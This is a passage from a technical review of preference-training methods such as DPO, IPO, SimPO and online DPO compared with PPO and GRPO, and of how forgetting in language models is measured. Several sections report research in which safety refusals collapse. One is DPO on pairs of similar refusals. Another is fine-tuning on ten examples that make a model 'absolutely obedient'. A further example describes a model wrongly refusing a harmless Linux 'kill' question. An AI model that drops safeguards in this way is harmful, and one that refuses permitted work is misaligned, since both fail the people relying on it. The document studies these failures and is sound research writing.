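To compute probabilities, a model represents the text so far as one vector and each candidate token as another, and scores each token by the dot product of the two. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. A simplified example, with single numbers in place of vectors, shows how this can go wrong. "Yes" is +1, "No" is −1 and "Never" is −1.5. Training for "No" over "Never" moves the text's number by −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. This changes the score of "Never" by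 −0.75, that of "No" by −0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. The loss falls because "No" has gained on "Never", but "Yes" has gained the most. When two answers are alike, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with what made the chosen answer good.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the vectors that the model computes at each position. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

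$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

They ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, while in groups with low scores it rose. The edit distance between the two answers, which earlier work had suggested as a predictor, did not predict the effect.

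### Training for refusals that reduced refusals

*Unintentional Unalignment* shows that training a model with DPO to prefer refusals can make it refuse unsafe prompts less often. The experiment used two models that already refused most of these prompts. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, an automatic judge labelled them, and the model was then trained on the resulting pairs. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts.

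For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of the rejected refusal and can also lower that of the chosen one. Training only on pairs of two harmful answers caused the same drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the drop returned when more pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term that rewards the chosen answer's probability also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less.

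This is damage to an ability the model already had, on the same prompts used for training. It probably isn't typical, because DPO has made many models better at following general instructions, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. The danger seems greatest when a developer tries to strengthen a behaviour the model already shows often, since its two answers to a prompt will then tend to be similar.

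Later papers describe this problem in more detail but do not solve it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a training run where the chosen answer's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout. A developer who checks only the first steps could miss the decline. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured how a single training step affects answers outside the pair. The probability of an unrelated answer hardly changed, but answers similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. The same effect could lower the probability of a chosen answer that resembles the rejected one.

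Proposed remedies now go beyond filtering. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the objective with other measures of distance and examines which ones keep the derivation workable without driving both probabilities to zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue and links it to pairs with weak or ambiguous preferences.

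### How far DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning

The subtitle of the DPO paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model". On this view, DPO gives the same result as fitting a reward model and then maximising its score under a KL penalty. This holds mathematically if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' preferences, the pairs cover the answers that matter, and training reaches the optimum, but any of these conditions can fail.

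In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) examine coverage with an example that has three possible answers and one preference pair, in which raters chose answer 1 over answer 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| The policy that PPO finds | 100% | 0% | 0% |

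The DPO loss reaches its minimum once answer 2 has zero probability, no matter which answers gain that probability. PPO cannot produce the policy in the middle row, because giving any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model would make the KL penalty infinite.

Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so this case is extreme. But the difference remains if the reference model gives answer 3 a probability of 0.1%. The policy in the middle row still minimises the DPO loss. Under PPO, the same policy would keep sampling answer 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the KL penalty would subtract 0.68 points of reward each time. PPO would adopt this policy only if the reward model scored answer 3 well above answer 1. That can happen, since reward models also make mistakes on unfamiliar answers, but the penalty offers some protection. When Xu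 and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that no pair covered from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated answers of this kind, but the KL penalty kept PPO away from them.

The claim that training reaches the optimum also depends on the network. The DPO paper's proof assumes that a policy can give every answer any probability, but a real network uses one set of weights for all prompts and can't adjust each answer independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the network can't express the true reward, DPO converges to the expressible reward whose predicted choices are closest to the raters' choices, with each comparison weighted by how often it occurs. Two developers whose raters agree on everything could therefore get different policies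 just because their datasets contain different numbers of each comparison. There is also no guarantee when training stops short of the optimum. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that no theory establishes how much a given decrease in the DPO loss raises the expected reward.

The Bradley–Terry condition is a problem because most datasets contain only one judgement per pair. The data then look as if raters preferred the chosen answer 100% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry model can match only with an infinite gap in reward. So the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and its exact minimum gives the rejected answer zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. Reward models have the same flaw in principle, but in practice their scores stay finite, so PPO's KL penalty can balance them.

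### IPO: a target for the margin

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to address this. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains their reasoning. IPO drops the reward and works with the probability $p$ that raters prefer an answer to one drawn from a fixed comparison distribution. Its best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,p(y)/\tau}$$

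where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$. That is 2.7 for $\tau = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\tau = 0.1$, but it is finite even when raters are unanimous. The formula also keeps the comparison distribution apart from the reference model, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this to study their effects separately.

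The corresponding loss for a preference pair, with $u$ again standing for an answer's log-ratio, is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left( u(y_w) - u(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the two log-ratios should differ by exactly 5 nats. If they differ by more, the gradient reduces the difference, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), DPO overfit in an experiment on a small artificial problem, but IPO did not.

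However, IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement. In both versions of the worked example, the log-ratios differ by 5, so the IPO loss is zero whether the chosen answer becomes 20 times more likely or seven times less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) states that the DPO and IPO losses control the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, but not how far either probability moves from the reference model. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO.

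A fixed target also can't correct every ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO adds a constant to the reference model's own preference. For the pair that starts at −60 and −48, the chosen answer is 12 nats behind the rejected one, so a gain of 5 still leaves it 7 behind.

### SimPO: no reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, start from the same mismatch between the training loss and the answers that a model actually writes. After DPO training, they found, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Their method, SimPO, uses that average as the reward and does without a reference model:

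$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer should lead. Long answers have lower total log-probabilities, and without dividing by length, the model tended towards longer and worse text. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5, which is not comparable with DPO's $\beta$ values.

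Suppose the chosen answer in the worked example has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 50, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. If the log-probabilities end at −42 and −50, the per-token averages are −0.70 and −1.00 and the loss is 0.91. If they end at −47 and −55, the averages are −0.78 and −1.10 and the loss is 0.89. The loss is slightly lower in the second case even though the chosen answer has become less likely, so SimPO doesn't rule out displacement either.

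SimPO did well on chat benchmarks. The following figures, corrected for answer length, come from AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Both starting models have 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Mistral, SFT on public chat data | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
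| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

On MT-Bench, where a judge grades single answers from 1 to 10, the three methods scored within 0.3 points of one another with Mistral-Instruct, so the AlpacaEval gaps may partly reflect what that benchmark measures. IPO's weaker results also suggest that its stronger theoretical basis matters less in practice than one might expect. SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss limits drift. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to prevent forgetting.

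### Comparisons with PPO

The first results favoured DPO. In the *Direct Preference Optimization* experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

Xu and colleagues suspected that PPO could do much better with the right settings. On the easiest problems in a programming benchmark, their basic PPO version cut a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy brought it up to 44.4%. With these changes, PPO beat DPO throughout their tests:

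- **General dialogue.** They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 170,000 human comparisons. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties.
- **Safety.** PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO 95.8%. PPO's answers were also much more helpful, according to a separate scoring model.
- **Competitive programming.** The 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none and often wrote meaningless code.

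The programming result provides little evidence about training on human preferences. PPO's reward was exact because it came from running test cases, while DPO's training data was correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, none of which the model had written.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* made a more even comparison. It trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with both methods on the same five preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO did better with every dataset, but by an average of only 0.7 points. Compared with DPO, it scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

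Some of these averages depend on a single dataset. On votes collected by Chatbot Arena in 2023, safety fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point. The choice of preference data also mattered much more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

In the results table of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO again scores slightly higher than DPO when the base model is Llama 3 8B (64.9 against 64.1), although one sentence in the paper's text puts DPO ahead. A much larger reward model raised PPO's score to 65.8.

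### Online and iterative DPO

These comparisons change both the loss and the source of the training answers. PPO trains on answers that the current policy has just generated, while standard DPO trains on answers collected beforehand.

Old answers become less informative as the policy changes. If training lowers a rejected answer's probability from one in a million to one in a billion, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin widens by 0.69 and the loss falls, but users would not have seen the answer at either probability. The policy may also have picked up new faults that appear in none of the pairs. The DPO paper recommends starting with answers sampled from the SFT model itself. When that isn't possible, as with a public dataset from another model, it suggests first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers.

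Xu and colleagues tested how much this mismatch matters for safety. DPO reached a safety rate of 55.4% when the starting model had never seen data like the preference pairs. Fine-tuning the model first on the dataset's safe answers raised the rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs whose two answers had the same safety label then raised it to 95.8%, but dropping the pairs of two safe answers made the model much less helpful.

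*Iterative DPO* deals with the mismatch by repeating the process in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes new answers, a reward model or a rater labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. In the same safety experiment, four rounds gave safety rates of 86.7%, 99.7%, 99.9% and 99.9%. This matched PPO on safety, but the answers remained less helpful. *Online DPO* samples new answers before every weight update.

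Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied only how many updates passed before the model that generates the answers received the latest weights. In their offline runs, the starting model generated all the answers, so the data came from the model itself but became outdated as it trained. They compared these runs with GRPO runs that used new answers sampled for every update. GRPO has largely replaced PPO in this kind of experiment.

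One set of runs used ordinary user requests. A reward model scored several answers to each request, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. The figures below come from two chat benchmarks, each with two GPT-4 models as judges.

| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
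| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh answers made a bigger difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Whether online DPO or GRPO did better depended on the benchmark and the judge. A second set of runs used math problems, with a program that checked the final answer. On a standard test of 500 problems, the starting model scored 47.4% and offline DPO 53.7%. Online DPO and GRPO both scored between 58% and 59%, and so did DPO when the model generating the answers got new weights only every 100 updates. Apparently the answers don't have to come from the latest weights, so a developer can generate a large batch in parallel.

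These results fit poorly with those of Xu and colleagues, who found that even iterative DPO produced worse models than SFT at competitive programming. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues used solutions from the dataset as the chosen answers, because their model often failed to write any correct program. Lanchantin and colleagues instead skipped a problem when all the sampled answers were right or all were wrong.

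More recent evidence doesn't point to a general winner either. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to write plans for another agent. DPO achieved a success rate of 21% and GRPO 18%, which is a small difference on one narrow task.

Online DPO loses much of DPO's simplicity because it has to generate answers during training and label them with a reward model, a checking program or a steady supply of human judgements. It still needs no value model. Using a learned reward model also brings back the risk that the policy exploits the reward model's errors.

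Fresh answers alone don't prevent likelihood displacement either. The models whose refusal rates collapsed had written both answers in every pair. Iterative DPO made the model in the other safety experiment safer, so such a collapse isn't inevitable. But as a policy improves, its two answers to a prompt tend to become more alike, and pairs of similar answers are the most likely to lower the chosen answer's probability.

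## What counts as forgetting and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities or behaviour caused by training on something new. The term comes from work on small neural networks. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, such as 1 + 7, until it got them all right, and then trained it on the 17 that contain a 2. According to French's (1999) review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to 1% after five more. After 15 rounds, the network got none of the old sums right. By contrast, earlier experiments had shown that people forget old word pairs gradually as they learn new ones.

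Researchers don't agree on a threshold for "catastrophic" forgetting. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for forgetting in language models, sets it at a relative fall of more than 20%, so a score of 50 would have to drop below 40; a drop to 39 counts, but one to 41 doesn't. Other papers use the word for losses of a few points.

### What a model can lose

The loss researchers discuss most is the *alignment tax*, a decline in general abilities such as translation or arithmetic. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model that goes from 64 to 61 has an alignment tax of 3 points. The result depends on which earlier model is used for comparison, because a comparison with the base model also includes any damage from SFT.

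Papers use "safety tax" and "alignment tax" in different senses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses "safety tax" for both lost ability and the difficulty of implementing a method, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "alignment tax" for a loss of variety in answers. The narrow sense, lost general ability, is the most useful for studying forgetting.

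A model can also lose preferences it learned in an earlier round. For example, a model trained to answer briefly may become wordy on every topic after later training on medical questions where raters like detail. A test of general knowledge won't show this if the answers are still correct. One way to detect it is to check whether the policy still favours the chosen answers in the old preference pairs, as *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) does for repeated DPO.

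Safety behaviour can disappear after fine-tuning on only a few examples. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. The share of harmful requests that it resisted fell from 100% to 0%.

These losses can occur together. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the TRACE benchmark, on which training aligned models on one task after another reduced their general ability, instruction following and safety.

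### Changes that are not forgetting

Developers use preference training to change a model's behaviour, so a difference between the old and new models isn't necessarily forgetting. Thede and colleagues count only systematic changes that do harm, and note that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. For example, shorter answers may suit a voice assistant but annoy a lawyer. A test can measure the change in length, but someone has to decide whether it is harmful.

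Loss of variety is also different from forgetting. A policy that used to give two good answers equally often and now gives the first 98% of the time may still retain everything it needs to produce the second. A test that samples one answer per question won't detect the change if both answers are correct. The loss matters when a user wants ten ideas for a story, but not when they want the capital of Peru. Reward over-optimisation, described earlier, is not forgetting either.

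### Spurious forgetting

A model can fail a test even though it still has the knowledge the test asks for. Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting* and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given task. (This has nothing to do with alignment to human preferences.)

To separate the two, they trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about those people. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

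In a recovery test, they then retrained the damaged model on questions about half of the old material and tested it on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so correct answers had to come from knowledge that had survived. The model got nearly 100% right when they ran this test after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and 96% when they ran it at the end.

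Safety behaviour came back just as easily. Ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the obedient Llama model back to about 99%. But this is weaker evidence that something had survived, since ten refusals might also teach refusal to a model that had never learned it. To tell the difference, one would need to know how fast a model without safety training learns from the same ten examples.

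In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer could partly recover old facts without retraining on them. They trained it on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and then declined slowly. When the new answers overlapped with both A and B, recall of both declined slowly and steadily.

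Their explanation comes from a much smaller network that behaves in the same way:

1. All the new answers lie in one part of the vocabulary, so early training pushes the internal vectors for all facts in a common direction, towards that part.
2. The facts in A keep their positions relative to one another, but the output layer now favours answers from the wrong part of the vocabulary.
3. As the network learns the individual new facts, the common shift starts to get in their way. A normalisation step fixes the length of each vector, so a large shift leaves little room for what distinguishes one fact from another. Training therefore reverses the shift, and the facts in A become readable again.
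4. Small changes to individual facts keep adding up in the meantime, and these cause the slow decline.

When Palit and colleagues removed the part of the update that acts on the shared direction, the small network recalled A almost completely. Removing a single direction from each weight update also restored old facts in a pretrained language model. Palit and colleagues call only the slow erosion "catastrophic", even though the early collapse is more dramatic. None of these experiments used preference training, so they show that spurious forgetting is possible but not how much of the alignment tax it explains.

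*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests less demanding checks: rewording the prompt, adding a few solved examples to it, and measuring whether the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text. If a better prompt restores the ability, the knowledge was still there. Measuring what remains is an old idea. French describes a "savings" measure, which records how long a network takes to relearn what it seems to have forgotten. Some networks relearned very quickly, but later work showed that not all forgetting was so easily reversed.

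The user is affected the same way whether the model has lost an ability or only stopped applying it. The developer needs to know which happened, because that determines whether ten examples will fix the problem or a new training run is needed.

### A refusal and a rejected format

Suppose a model used to explain how to kill a process on a Linux computer and now refuses, apparently because of the word "kill". An accuracy test marks the refusal as wrong, just as it would if the model had forgotten the command. CapTrack separates these cases by testing what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. Under this scheme, the model has become less willing to answer but has probably kept its knowledge, which a reworded question could confirm. The refusal is still a loss because the question was harmless, whereas refusing to explain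 how to kill a person would be the intended result of safety training.

The other awkward case is a right answer that the scorer rejects. For example, the correct option is "B: 12", the scorer accepts only the letter, and the model writes "12". If the instructions required a letter and the model used to give one, it has become worse at following instructions but not at arithmetic. If the instructions didn't specify a format, the rejection is a scoring error, not forgetting.

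Such errors can be large. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a scorer that required an exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, partly because they were paraphrases. A looser scorer rejected only 19 but accepted 2 of 26 wrong answers, whereas the strict one accepted none. This matters for forgetting because fine-tuning changes how models write. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, found that smaller models and models fine-tuned for medicine were more likely to give the right option in the wrong format. Its scorer therefore accepts the letter, the text of the answer or both. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) also reports the share of responses that don't begin with a valid option. If that share rises after training, part of any fall in accuracy may come from formatting.

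### Why averages hide losses

Even a perfect scorer can miss forgetting if it reports only the average. Take a test of 100 questions on which a model gets 70 right both before and after training:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong before training | 10 | 20 |

Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model gets ten of 100 questions wrong that it used to get right, and ten right that it used to get wrong. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that the gains don't cancel out the losses, since knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They count the two separately. Forgetting is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and *backward transfer* is the share that go from wrong to right.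 In this example, both are 10%.

An average over different skills can also hide a large loss in one of them. After Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on a broad knowledge test and by 0.7% on following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

### Correcting for guesses

Most large knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so some answers that seem forgotten were never known. A model may guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. If it guesses at random on true/false questions both times, an average of 25% of the questions will count as forgotten.

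Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of questions it gets right by luck is then $(1-a)/(k-1)$. With four options and 70% accuracy, that comes to 10%, so the model knows 60 answers and guesses 40, of which it gets ten right. The corrected measure subtracts the lucky answers that one would expect to turn wrong:

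$$F_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\; 0\right)$$

In the example, the formula subtracts 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, which leaves 7% forgetting.

This correction is probably too small. The formula gives each lucky guess a 30% chance of being wrong the second time, which is the error rate over the whole test. But if the model still doesn't know the answer and guesses again, it will be wrong 75% of the time. Guessing alone would then turn about 7.5 right answers into wrong ones, give or take 2.5, so losing ten right answers would be weak evidence that the model had forgotten anything. The paper also misstates the result for its example of a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, putting corrected forgetting at about 6% when the formula gives 8%.

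Real models don't guess evenly either. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes models that calculate a wrong value and then pick the nearest option. A model may also repeat the same wrong guess, which produces fewer chance changes than the formula predicts. Running the original model twice on the same questions directly measures how many answers change without any training.

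### Harmon and colleagues' comparison

Harmon and colleagues applied the corrected measure to almost 30 pairs of models, each made up of a public model and the checkpoint its developers had trained it from. They used 12 public benchmarks and sorted the questions into nine groups, such as logic, mathematics and culture. Models reasoned step by step before choosing an option. Base models also saw a few solved examples to teach them the format.

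The table shows the corrected shares of questions lost and gained over all groups. Ranges cover the different models in a row.

| Training | Models | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| From base to instruct model | Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B; Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
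| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ-32B; three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| The same, for a maths model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning training from an instruct model, little data | s1.1, 7B to 32B; LIMO 32B, two versions | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| The same, much data | INTELLECT-2, OpenThinker and Nemotron models, 7B to 32B | 1.3–17.7% | 1.4–9.7% |
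| Maths training, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

OpenMath2 has its own row because the paper lists it among models trained from an instruct model, but its starting scores are identical to those of the Llama 3.1 base model.

Most of these losses were moderate, and gains often matched or exceeded them. Larger models usually lost less. In the s1.1 family, for example, the loss fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion. INTELLECT-2 seems to have barely changed during training, so its 1.3% loss and 1.4% gain roughly indicate the noise for a strong model.

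The totals hide large differences between subjects. From base to instruct version, the models lost 4 to 9% of the mathematics questions and gained 14 to 22%. In the culture group, they lost 12 to 25% and gained 3 to 8%. That group contains just two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, so it can't support a general claim about cultural knowledge.

Formatting explains part of the worst results. The Nemotron models, trained to reason about code, lost 15 to 18%, but they often put their answers inside Python code or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes ignored the prompt and produced random text in several languages. The Qwen coding models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when Harmon and colleagues gave them a plain chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included examples. Some of the gains probably don't reflect new knowledge either,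 since instruct models need less careful prompting to answer correctly. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

They also tried averaging the weights from before and after training, but this did not reliably reduce forgetting. One of the averaged models repeated words and typically gave no final answer.

### What this says about preference training

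No row in the table isolates the effect of DPO or PPO. Developers usually make an instruct model with SFT followed by preference training, and Harmon and colleagues compare only the models before and after both stages. Preference training could have caused most of the 7 to 13% loss, or it could have repaired some of the damage from SFT. For reasoning models, they group SFT and reinforcement learning together because the two showed similar patterns. They also left the safety questions out of every comparison that starts from a base model, since solved examples in the prompt would bias the answers. Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of how well a model retains translation, long-form writing or preferences from an earlier round.

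Thede and colleagues tested DPO separately. They trained seven instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal and medical data, using either 60,000 example answers or 126,000 preference pairs. DPO caused less forgetting than further training on example answers, and when used as a second stage, it recovered some of what the first stage had lost. This supports the possibility that preference training repairs damage, but the results are average changes per benchmark, so gains may hide individual losses.

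Accuracy alone can miss other changes in a model's behavior. In a narrower experiment, reported in *Forward versus Backward* (2026), DPO training on reasoning problems made models more accurate, but they flagged a smaller share of their own errors when checking their work. The share fell from 67.8% before training to 44.7% and 46.3% in two differently trained versions. The models may have become overconfident, or the remaining errors may have been harder to spot. Telling which would require giving the original and trained models the same wrong answers to check.

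## Why some updates forget more than others

Two training runs can teach a model the same task but damage its older abilities by very different amounts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim that the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, accounts for most of the difference. They also claim that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT because reinforcement learning reaches the same accuracy at a smaller divergence.

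Surprisingly, they measure the change in the model's outputs on the new task. Forgetting happens on old tasks, and earlier researchers had linked it to output changes there. Measuring on the new task is more practical because the developer already has its prompts, while nobody can list all of a language model's old tasks.

### The experiments in RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, some with SFT and others with GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty, so the objective did not reward staying close to the starting model. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the maths solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. They tested for forgetting with six benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding.

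Comparing single runs would be unfair because a method that learns little also forgets little. The researchers trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. GRPO raised accuracy on the new task with hardly any change in older abilities, while SFT's gains came with losses elsewhere, most steeply in maths. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

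Testing which quantity predicts forgetting takes far more training runs than is practical with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy task. A small network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so both "0" and "8" are correct for a picture of a 4. The network has also learned to classify pictures of clothing. Forgetting is the decline in its ability to classify clothing after further training on digits alone.

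They fitted a quadratic curve for each candidate predictor, using about 500 runs and checkpoints per method. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Change from the starting network | R² in the digit task |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task (starting network first) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task (trained network first) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
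| Squared-difference (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |

Large changes to the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. This matters for LoRA, which restricts changes to the weights rather than to the outputs. For the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates, but other explanations are possible.

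Longer or harsher training could produce a good fit by increasing both KL and forgetting, but the digit task offers better evidence than the fit alone. One set of SFT labels called every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another split the even digits between 0 and 4 and the odd ones between 1 and 5. The two sets led to different trade-offs, but forgetting followed the same curve when plotted against KL. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels lay closest to the network's original outputs and ran SFT on those. The network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning, so the SFT loss itself was not the problem.

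What they lack, as they acknowledge, is an account of why a large shift on the new task should damage the old ones.

### The model's own answers or negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the gap. It trains on answers that the current policy has just sampled, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

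| | Learns from right answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current policy | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Answers collected beforehand | SFT | SimPO |

The 1–0 version of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled anew for each batch. It forgot about as little as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. At equal accuracy, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE also stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence. In this test of one task and one 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting depended on where the answers came from and hardly at all on negative examples.

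### Why sampling keeps a policy close

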